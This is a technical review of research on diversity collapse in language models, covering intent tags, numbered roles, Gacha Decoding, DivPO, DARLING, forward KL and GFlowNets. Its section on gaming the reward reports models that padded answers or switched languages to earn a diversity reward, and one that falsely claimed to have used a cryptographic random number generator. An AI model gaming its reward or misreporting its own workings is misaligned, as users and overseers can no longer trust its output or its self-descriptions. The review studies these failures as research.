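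Before pretraining, a language model wrote tags, such as "TOPIC: family relationships", for each passage in the documents, which had been split up for this purpose. The new model learned to predict the tags from the preceding text and then the passage from its tags. In fine-tuning, each example contained a prompt, tags and a response, but only errors in the response affected the training, except in 0.3% of examples, where the tag names, such as "TOPIC", also counted to keep the format stable. The model therefore learned how to follow a set of tags without learning which tags the fine-tuning data favoured. In use, the model writes tags and then a reply, and the user sees only the reply.

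#### The sixfold figure

The table gives story diversity for three sizes of model, in billions of parameters.

| Model | 0.6 | 1 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Base model trained with tags | 8.51 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| After fine-tuning with shielded tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same model when it skips the tags | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

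In the largest model, ordinary fine-tuning reduced diversity by 1.68, while the model with shielded tags scored 0.26 below the ordinary base model. The paper's claim of six times less collapse is based on this comparison. If the scores are in bits, the unit the paper uses elsewhere, the effective number of labels fell by about 69% with ordinary fine-tuning and 16% with shielded tags. The improvement was smaller in the other models, at 3.7 times for the smallest and 2.3 times for the middle one. The loss from ordinary fine-tuning didn't grow steadily with size in these three models, unlike in the released ones.

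The choice of judge also affects the result. The same Qwen model wrote the training tags and labelled the finished stories. When Springer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label stories from the largest models at the same temperature, the shielded model scored 8.10 and the ordinary one 7.39, half the difference the Qwen judge found. The new method scores higher with both judges, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

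The gain came with little loss of ability. The largest shielded model averaged 62.3% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method also generally raised embedding diversity on three sets of chat prompts.

Springer and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in a controlled experiment, fine-tuning models on sets of about 200,000 stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on more varied topics wrote stories on more varied topics. With shielded tags, the variety in the training data had much less effect. In a parallel test that varied the author's persona, such as "a hopeless romantic" or "a pedant", the data made almost no difference.

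#### Whether the intents hold up

The tags clearly influence the replies, because diversity fell to about the level of ordinary fine-tuning when the model skipped them. It is less clear how closely the replies follow the tags. One printed story has the tags "LOCATION:Baghdad" and "ENTITY:Mir Hussein". Its opening mentions Mir Hussein, but the story takes place in "a quiet corner of the world" and starts with a woman named Amira.

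Shielding also doesn't keep the intents fixed, because the same network writes both tags and replies, so training on replies can change which tags it tends to write. The two smaller models scored 0.64 and 0.60 lower than their own tagged base models, while the largest model's score didn't drop. The scores don't show whether the smaller models' tags became less varied or their replies followed the tags less closely.

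The experiments also do not isolate the benefit of shielding. Springer and colleagues applied their fine-tuning to a base model that had never seen tags, and it scored only 7.06 at 1 billion parameters. But that run also let fine-tuning change the tags, so either difference could explain the lower score.

All this training was supervised. Reinforcement learning could make the replies less varied even if the intents stayed the same. Suppose the model intends equally often to give a compliment, ask about museums and tell an anecdote about Paris, and these replies earn rewards of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. Following its intents earns the model 1.07 on average, while always asking about museums earns 1.2. A reward that depends only on the reply therefore encourages the model to ignore its intents. To prevent this, a designer could reward replies for matching their intents, or penalise the model for departing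 from a reference model that follows them.

### Numbered roles and a reward for being different

*Forty Shades of Blue* applies reinforcement learning to a related idea, mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MODA). A mode is a numbered role that the program adds to the model's instructions, such as "You are role 3". The roles come with no description of what to write, so the model has to learn during training what to do differently in each one. For every training prompt, the model writes one reply in each of six roles.

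#### The objective

Each reply earns

reward = quality + 100 × gate × difference − penalties

The difference term compares a reply with the most similar of the other five:

difference = [1 − cos(reply, nearest other reply)] / 2

Suppose three of the replies are two compliments and a question. The compliments have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the question. If we ignore the other three replies, each compliment scores 0.05 and the question scores 0.40. Using average distances instead would give each compliment 0.225, because both are far from the question. Using the nearest reply gives a compliment little credit until it becomes less similar to the other compliment.

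The gate is 1 if a reply is good enough and 0 otherwise, so the model can't earn credit for replies that are merely strange. To set the standard, the researchers sampled five replies to each prompt from the original model and scored them with a reward model:

threshold = lowest score + α (highest score − average score)

If the lowest, average and highest scores are 2, 5 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5, so a reply can pass even if it scores somewhat below the original model's average. Above the threshold, the quality term keeps rising but soon levels off, so a reply that is slightly better than a good one gains little. Penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting discourage other ways of making replies look different. Training also includes a KL penalty.

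#### Results

The table compares Qwen3-8B before and after training, without written reasoning. Each test has its own quality scale.

| Test | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | 0.132 → 0.482 | 1.83 → 4.40 | – |
| NoveltyBench | 0.224 → 0.470 | 2.36 → 4.19 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Scientific hypotheses | 0.144 → 0.547 | 1.91 → 4.91 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| Ideas for research papers | 0.155 → 0.176 | 1.94 → 2.10 | 4.25 → 3.96 |

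Diversity rose sharply on three of the four tests. The paper gives no quality score for the chat replies, but it does report the model's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, which rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. The model answered those benchmarks without a role, so the results show that training didn't harm its ordinary answers, but not whether the varied chat replies were good.

That gap matters more for the version that reasons before answering. Its embedding distance on chat rose from 0.136 to 0.909. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, replies to unrelated requests were about 0.8 to 0.9 apart. The two studies may not use comparable embeddings, but replies that far apart may have little to do with the prompt. On NoveltyBench, this version's quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39, so the gate probably didn't exclude all the poor replies.

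Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades and the original gave 18. Asked for a well-received book, the original named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in all six printed replies. The trained model named a different book in each of its six roles, but four of the titles contained "Night" or "Midnight". A model can evidently develop new habits while avoiding its old answers.

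#### What the roles contribute

The researchers trained other versions with parts of the method removed or changed. These runs were shorter, which probably explains why full MODA scored only 0.257 here.

| Version | Embedding distance on chat |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.132 |
| Roles in the prompt, no training | 0.145 |
| Trained with roles, quality reward only | 0.131 |
| Full reward, one role | 0.239 |
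| Full reward, six roles | 0.257 |
| Trained with roles, difference reward only | 0.993 |

The run with a quality reward alone tests whether structure can prevent collapse, because its program assigned six roles and so the choice of role could not narrow. Its replies were still no more varied than the original model's, and slightly less varied than those of the untrained model with the same roles. Nothing in the reward encouraged the model to give the roles different meanings. The drop is small, partly because the original model's replies varied little to begin with.

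Most of the gain came from the difference reward. A model with just one role achieved about 86% of the full method's gain, because the reward still compared its replies to the same prompt with one another. Six roles might matter more in longer training. Rewarding difference alone produced the most varied replies, but accuracy fell to 10.7% when the model answered benchmark questions in its roles. Full MODA reached 71.6% under the same conditions.

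MODA's intents are numbers, which have no content for a reply to follow, so the usual test of whether a reply follows its intent doesn't quite apply. The nearest equivalent is whether each role behaves in its own consistent way. The paper reports that some roles developed recognisable habits, but it doesn't measure how common this was. The difference reward is also based on meaning, so six questions about different subjects could score highly even if they shared one intent.

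### An outside test of writing the plan first

In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their method with a prompted form of IFG, in which the model wrote a plan at a temperature of 1.2, then wrote the reply in a separate step. They sampled 512 replies per prompt from two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling Large. To keep bad replies from inflating the Vendi score, they calculated it only over replies that reached 95% of the average quality of ordinary sampling.

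| Model and method | Chat | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, ordinary sampling | 2.62 | 6.26 |
| GPT-OSS, plan first | 3.42 | 5.94 |
| GPT-OSS, Gacha Decoding | 15.01 | 12.84 |
| Inkling, ordinary sampling | 2.75 | 6.39 |
| Inkling, plan first | 3.60 | 6.00 |
| Inkling, Gacha Decoding | 17.31 | 12.12 |

Writing a plan first raised chat diversity by about 31% in both models but slightly lowered story diversity. Inkling's story diversity rose from 6.47 to 6.91 when stories below the quality standard were included, but the share of its stories that met the standard fell from 89% to 40%.

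This was a fairly mild test of IFG. In the Paris example, a temperature of 1.2 raises the effective number of intents only from 1.8 to 2.2. *Intent Factored Generation* also tuned both temperatures, and for chat it fine-tuned the model to write intents. The results show that simply asking for a plan and modestly raising the temperature does not reliably produce varied replies.

#### Letting a program choose the intent

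Gacha Decoding has a program choose the intent instead of the model. The model first names a few decisions that will shape the reply, such as a story's setting and narrator. It then lists options for the first decision (at least 24 in chat), and the program picks one at random with equal probabilities. The options for each later decision depend on the earlier picks. Finally, the model lists eight complete plans, the program picks one, and the model writes the reply.

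The gains were large in commercial models too. With 256 chat replies per prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.12 with this method and 1.84 with ordinary sampling. When asked for a horror story about an apartment in Singapore, it wrote several in the second person with this method and none with the others.

In one variation, Geng and colleagues had the model pick from its own lists. On chat, diversity fell from 10.61 to 5.34 for Opus 4.8 and from 8.24 to 3.95 for GPT-5.5, because the models favoured options near the middle of the list. Among these studies, this is the clearest evidence that a model can choose from a narrow range of intents even when it has just written out the alternatives. Listing the options didn't by itself increase diversity. The models scored slightly higher, at 5.73 and 4.58, when they made each decision without a list.

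#### Whether the replies followed the plans

Geng and colleagues also removed all randomness from the wording by having the model always choose the likeliest next word. The entropy of the reply given the plan in the identity is then zero, so any variety has to come from the plans. GPT-OSS's chat score fell only from 10.08 to 9.62, and Inkling's stayed at 11.65, so the plans had a strong effect on the replies. These scores don't show how often replies differed from one another without carrying out every decision in their plans.

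The method also worked better in more capable models. Across five Qwen3.5 models, those that followed instructions better gave less varied chat replies under ordinary sampling but more varied ones with Gacha Decoding. The gap Springer and colleagues found in larger models may therefore reflect how models reply by default more than what they can produce.

When all options have equal probability, a poor option is as likely to be chosen as a good one. Opus 4.8 gave valid answers to the prompt in 79.5% of its chat replies, compared with 94.8% under ordinary sampling. GPT-OSS did so in 63.6%, compared with 92.4%. The diversity scores leave out the invalid replies, but a person talking to the agent would still receive them. Each chat reply also takes seven steps of generation. A designer could have the program favour the better options, but if a reward determined how strongly it favoured them,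 the choice of intent could narrow again.

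## Experiments that change the training objective

Choosing an intent before generating the words does not change the reward, so a policy trained on that reward can still settle on a few intents. Other researchers keep the generation process the same and change the training objective.

### Learning from the rarer good replies

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO algorithm but changed the pairs of replies it trains on. For each prompt, the model writes a pool of replies and a reward model scores them. Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO) then contrasts the most unusual good reply with the most common bad one, whereas ordinary DPO contrasts the best with the worst. A setting, ρ, determines which replies count as good or bad. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, good replies score at least 7 and bad ones at most 3.

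Training then minimises the usual DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β ln [π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)])

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ is the rejected one, and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. If a compliment about Paris scores 10 and an anecdote that the model rarely produces scores 8, ordinary DPO would reinforce the compliment, while DivPO would reinforce the anecdote.

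In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Any reply in the right format earned 1 and any other earned 0, so all valid answers earned the same reward. The table shows results from 10,000 attempts, averaged over the three attributes. The totals come from multiplying the reported percentages.

| Model | Valid replies | Different values per 100 valid replies | Different values in total |
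|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,551 | 24.1 | about 1,100 |
| DPO | 9,999 | 8.5 | about 850 |
| DivPO | 9,980 | 54.1 | about 5,400 |

DPO gave fewer different values than the original model, even though it produced twice as many valid replies. DivPO gave over six times as many different values as DPO. The paper's "45.6% more diverse" is the gap in percentage points. The test closely matches the training criterion, because training for this version of DivPO favored people with rare names, cities or occupations.

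In a second task, the model listed five keywords for a story title, and an untrained copy of Llama turned each list into a story. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's. The stories contained only 15% more distinct words, perhaps partly because all stories share many ordinary words. The keywords work like a written intent, so this experiment combines both remedies by applying a diversity objective to the plan and leaving the wording to a fixed model.

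### Rewarding replies that differ from the others

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put diversity into the reward itself. Their method, DARLING, samples eight replies to each prompt and scores each one as

reward = quality × share of the other replies that differ from it

A classifier trained on the human labels from NoveltyBench decides whether two replies differ. Suppose the eight replies are five compliments, two questions and an anecdote, all with a quality of 1. Each compliment earns 0.43 because it differs from three of the other seven replies. Each question differs from six and earns 0.86, and the anecdote differs from all seven and earns 1.

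A kind of reply with probability p and quality u therefore earns an average reward of u(1 − p), which falls as that kind becomes more common. Without a KL penalty, training stops favouring any one kind when their average rewards are equal. If the compliment, question and anecdote have qualities of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0, this happens at probabilities of about 0.29, 0.41 and 0.29, for an effective number of 2.96. Inverse probability scaling would keep some insults, but here an insult with a quality of 0.5 would die out because it would earn at most 0.5 while the others earn 0.71.

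The table compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B after training on 10,000 real chat prompts. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, is how often GPT-4o rated a model's answers above GPT-4-turbo's.

| Model | Different replies out of ten | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| GRPO with higher rewards for unlikely replies | 3.53 | 45.6% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
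| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

The fall in variety from 5.28 to 2.08 is good evidence that training on a learned quality score can narrow chat replies, because both figures come from the same model, before and after training. The share of distinct four-word phrases fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%, so measuring wording alone would not have revealed the narrowing. The 70-billion-parameter Llama started with less variety, at 2.95. Training with GRPO lowered its score to 2.31, while training with DARLING raised it to 4.26.

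DARLING's advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests, partly because the benchmark's classifier and the reward's classifier were trained on the same human labels. DARLING also omits GRPO's step of dividing rewards by how much they vary within each group. Removing that step from ordinary GRPO raised its win rate to 52.6%, so more than half of DARLING's gain in quality over GRPO came from a change unrelated to diversity. But the same change raised GRPO's count of different replies only to 2.28, so the gain in variety did depend on the new reward.

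Training with DARLING instead of GRPO raised the share of competition mathematics problems solved on the first attempt by 3.5 percentage points for a small Qwen model and 1.9 points for a larger one. Within 128 attempts, the gains were 7.6 and 10.2 points.

*Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation* used a diversity reward in conversations of several turns between an English teacher and a simulated pupil. For the agent's first reply, the diversity term is

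−max(average overlap with the other sampled replies, γ)

The overlap between two replies depends on the longest series of words they share in the same order. Once average overlap falls to the threshold γ, reducing it further adds no reward, which discourages gibberish. A Qwen agent's diversity rose from 0.66 to 0.72, but supervised fine-tuning alone gave 0.76. A Llama agent's diversity stayed at 0.72. Both agents kept to the pupils' vocabulary better and received higher quality ratings. The main results include no agent trained without the diversity terms, so it is unclear how much variety these terms preserved.

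### Gaming the reward and losing quality

A model can earn a diversity reward without offering anything new. Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of four-word phrases found in no other reply. Models solving mathematics problems learned to switch languages or to add text after the answer, such as remarks on how hard the problem was. Their accuracy on the first attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for models trained on correctness alone. On chat prompts, the model trained with the phrase count gave 3.59 different replies out of ten, compared with 5.49 for the model trained with the classifier.

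A model may also be able to exploit the classifier. One user asked for a single shop to try first for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model said "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but justified each choice at length. Li, Zhang and colleagues consider the two Bellroy replies meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons. When a user asked for a number between 1 and 100, the trained model chose 53 in two of four replies. Three of the four also claimed that it had used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which a model that only writes text does not have.

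Designers can add safeguards, such as MODA's quality gate and its penalties for length and language switching. *DIVE* (2025) removes replies with extreme embeddings before selecting a varied training set, in case the most unusual ones are poor. Such a filter could also remove good but unusual replies.

Even without gaming, more diversity can mean lower quality. The table shows how stories from models trained with DivPO changed as Lanchantin and colleagues relaxed the standard for a good reply. A reward model supplied the quality scores.

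| Training | Different words | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

Whether rewarding diversity lowers quality may also depend on the task. DARLING beat quality-only training on creative writing, but on difficult mathematics and programming prompts its win rate was 31.1%, compared with 33.9% for quality-only training, though the margins of error overlap.

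### Penalising the loss of old replies

Another approach reverses the direction of the KL penalty. The usual penalty measures how far the new policy is from the reference model, while forward KL measures how far the reference model is from the new policy:

forward KL = Σ π_ref(y) ln [π_ref(y)/π(y)]

The reference model from the theory section gives the compliment, question and anecdote probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If training makes the agent always ask the question, the usual KL divergence is ln(1/0.3), or 1.20, and a high enough reward can outweigh it. Forward KL is infinite, because the trained agent gives the other two replies zero probability.

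The policy that maximises average reward minus b times forward KL is

π*(y) = b π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small difference in reward no longer has an exponential effect. The table compares the two penalties for the original Paris rewards of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. Equal weights don't mean that the penalties are equally strong, but the table shows how each responds as the weight falls.

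| Weight b | Question, usual KL | Effective number, usual KL | Question, forward KL | Effective number, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 2.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.71 |
| 0.02 | over 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.33 |

Forward KL therefore slows the narrowing without stopping it.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, applied this idea to models that write database queries or solve mathematics problems. Before training, the original model attempts every problem eight times. For Llama, problems with at least six correct answers formed an "easy" set. On harder problems, the model trains on the reward with no penalty. On easy ones, the method reduces forward KL by training the model on correct answers saved from the original model.

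The table shows the percentage of database questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in one attempt and within 16 attempts. The models were trained on questions from Bird and tested on a different collection, Spider.

| Model | Bird, 1 | Bird, 16 | Spider, 1 | Spider, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Usual KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
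| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |

Success within 16 attempts is an indirect sign of variety, since a model that keeps repeating one wrong method will keep failing. By this measure, every trained model did worse than the original. Forward KL did no better than the usual penalty on Bird but preserved more variety on Spider.

In a more direct test, Li, Zhou and colleagues built a model that answered database questions in five styles, each recognisable from its opening words. They then trained it and sampled 32 answers to each question. With the usual KL penalty, most answers were in a single style, while with forward KL the model continued to use several. In theory, the usual penalty should preserve the original proportions of styles that succeed equally often, so either one style succeeded more often or the learning process reduced the variety, as may have happened when GX-Chen and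 colleagues trained a model to output 1 or 2.

Keeping old answers can hinder learning better ones. A related version of the method used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically. When this version rehearsed answers to every training problem rather than only the easy ones, the trained model solved 76.6% of Bird questions within 16 attempts, more than the original model, but only 57.4% on the first attempt, fewer than a model trained using GRPO with no penalty.

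None of these tests involved dialogue. The closest evidence is the chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, in which reversing the KL direction produced more functionally different answers. Forward KL can't restore variety that the reference model lost during supervised fine-tuning.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each outcome with a probability proportional to its reward:

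P(x) = R(x)/Z

where Z is the total reward of all possible outcomes. This is the same target as inverse probability scaling. The network builds an outcome in steps, and training minimises

loss = [ln Z + Σ ln P(step) − ln R(x)]²

while also learning an estimate of Z. If the loss is zero for every outcome, multiplying the probabilities of an outcome's steps gives exactly R(x)/Z. This short form of the loss applies when there is only one order of steps that leads to each outcome.

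*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins-Thompson, 2026) used a GFlowNet to plan artificial conversations between tutors and students, and between people in distress and their supporters. The GFlowNet chooses a sequence of conversational moves, such as asking a question or making a suggestion, and a language model then writes the words. The reward is higher for plans that resemble real conversations.

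They compared the GFlowNet with a planner that had the same design and reward but used a basic reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise the reward, and with a language model that wrote whole conversations without a separate planner. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the words in all three cases. In the table, coverage is how much of the range of real conversations the artificial ones span, and fidelity is how closely they match typical real ones. A perfect match scores 1 on both.

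| Method | Tutoring: coverage | Tutoring: fidelity | Support: coverage | Support: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Planner that maximises reward | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| GFlowNet planner | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Both planners chose intents before a language model wrote the reply. This did not prevent collapse, as the planner that maximised the reward still converged on one dominant pattern in tutoring. Changing the objective restored much of the variety.

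A stronger version of the reward-maximising planner might have done better. If it had maximised the average of ln R plus an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, its best policy would have been the same as the GFlowNet's. The measures also partly describe the planned moves rather than the finished text, and Asthana and colleagues didn't test whether the text followed the plans. They aimed to create training data, so the results don't show how varied an agent's replies to a particular user would be.

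Distribution matching pursues a similar goal within small groups of samples. It comes from a different 2026 paper, also called *Beyond Mode Collapse*, which came up earlier in the dispute over the direction of the KL divergence. For each group of sampled answers, the method sets a target share for every answer:

target(i) = exp(r(i)/α) / Σ exp(r(j)/α)

It calculates the model's shares in the same way, with each answer's average log-probability per token in place of r/α. The penalty added to the GRPO loss is λ times the average squared difference between the two sets of shares. Answers with equal rewards have equal targets, so the penalty discourages the model from favouring one of them.

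The paper concludes that a perfect match would make the model sample answers in proportion to exp(r/α). This doesn't follow, because the calculation averages log-probabilities over tokens. Suppose two 20-token answers differ by 0.1 in average log-probability. Their calculated shares are 0.52 and 0.48, but the model is actually 7.4 times as likely to produce the first as the second. The method also can't bring back a kind of answer that no longer appears among the samples.

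On puzzles such as finding a short route through many points, solution quality averaged 43.9% with distribution matching and 40.1% with GRPO. In mathematics, the improvement was 2.0%. These figures measure how good the answers were, so they are only indirect evidence of variety.

### Using several rewards

Adding more rewards may seem the most direct answer to complaints about a "single objective". The usual method gives each reward a fixed weight and adds them up:

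r(y) = w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + …

The total is still one number, so it can serve as the reward in the earlier formula for the best policy under the usual KL penalty.

Suppose the compliment scores 1.0 for warmth and 0.2 for curiosity, the question 0.6 and 1.0, and the anecdote 0.8 and 0.5. With equal weights, the totals are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.65, and at a penalty weight of 0.05 the agent asks the question 94% of the time. If warmth has a weight of 0.9 and curiosity 0.1, it gives the compliment 98% of the time. One reply dominates in both cases, and the weights determine which. The dialogue experiments by Jaques, Saleh and their colleagues are consistent with this, since combining rewards did not make conversations more varied than using them separately.

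In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues address a different kind of diversity, disagreement among people. They argue that no single reward can represent groups with conflicting preferences. Their method learns a reward for each group and tries to raise the average reward of whichever group is worst off:

maximise over π: the smallest group average − b KL(π‖π_ref)

An objective that protects groups of people can preserve variety, but only when varied replies are the best way to protect them. If one group likes only compliments and another likes only questions, always sending compliments gives the second group no reward, while alternating gives each group an average of 0.5. But if both groups rate a bland remark at 0.6, always sending that remark is better still, ignoring the KL penalty.

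*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) rewrites the same objective as a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with weights that make the best achievable result as low as possible. The optimum therefore has the same exponential form, but the weights are no longer fixed in advance. The paper also states that all the weight falls on one group, but this is not true in general. In the example with only compliments and questions, giving the first group all the weight would produce mostly compliments and leave the second group worse off.

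Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on sentiment and conciseness with GPT-2, and on a larger scale with Tulu2-7B. They did not test the range of an agent's replies in conversation. *MPO* (2025) notes that competing objectives can make training unstable and that training several reward models is resource-intensive.

### Comparisons with intent-structured generation

*Forty Shades of Blue* compares DivPO with MODA, the method that assigns numbered roles, on the same Qwen3-8B model and held-out chat prompts. The strongest DivPO version reached an embedding distance of 0.274 and a Vendi score of 2.86, while MODA reached 0.482 and 4.40. MODA's accuracy on general benchmarks was also 7.0 percentage points higher.

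This result doesn't show that roles work better than a new objective, because most of MODA's gain came from its own reward for being different. DARLING might also have been a stronger baseline, since it beat DivPO on diversity and quality in tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues.

A fairer comparison, which none of these studies made, would train four agents from the same dialogue model, one with written intents, one with a diversity reward, one with both and one with neither. Researchers could then sample many replies from each agent at the same points in a conversation, count their intents and have people rate their quality.
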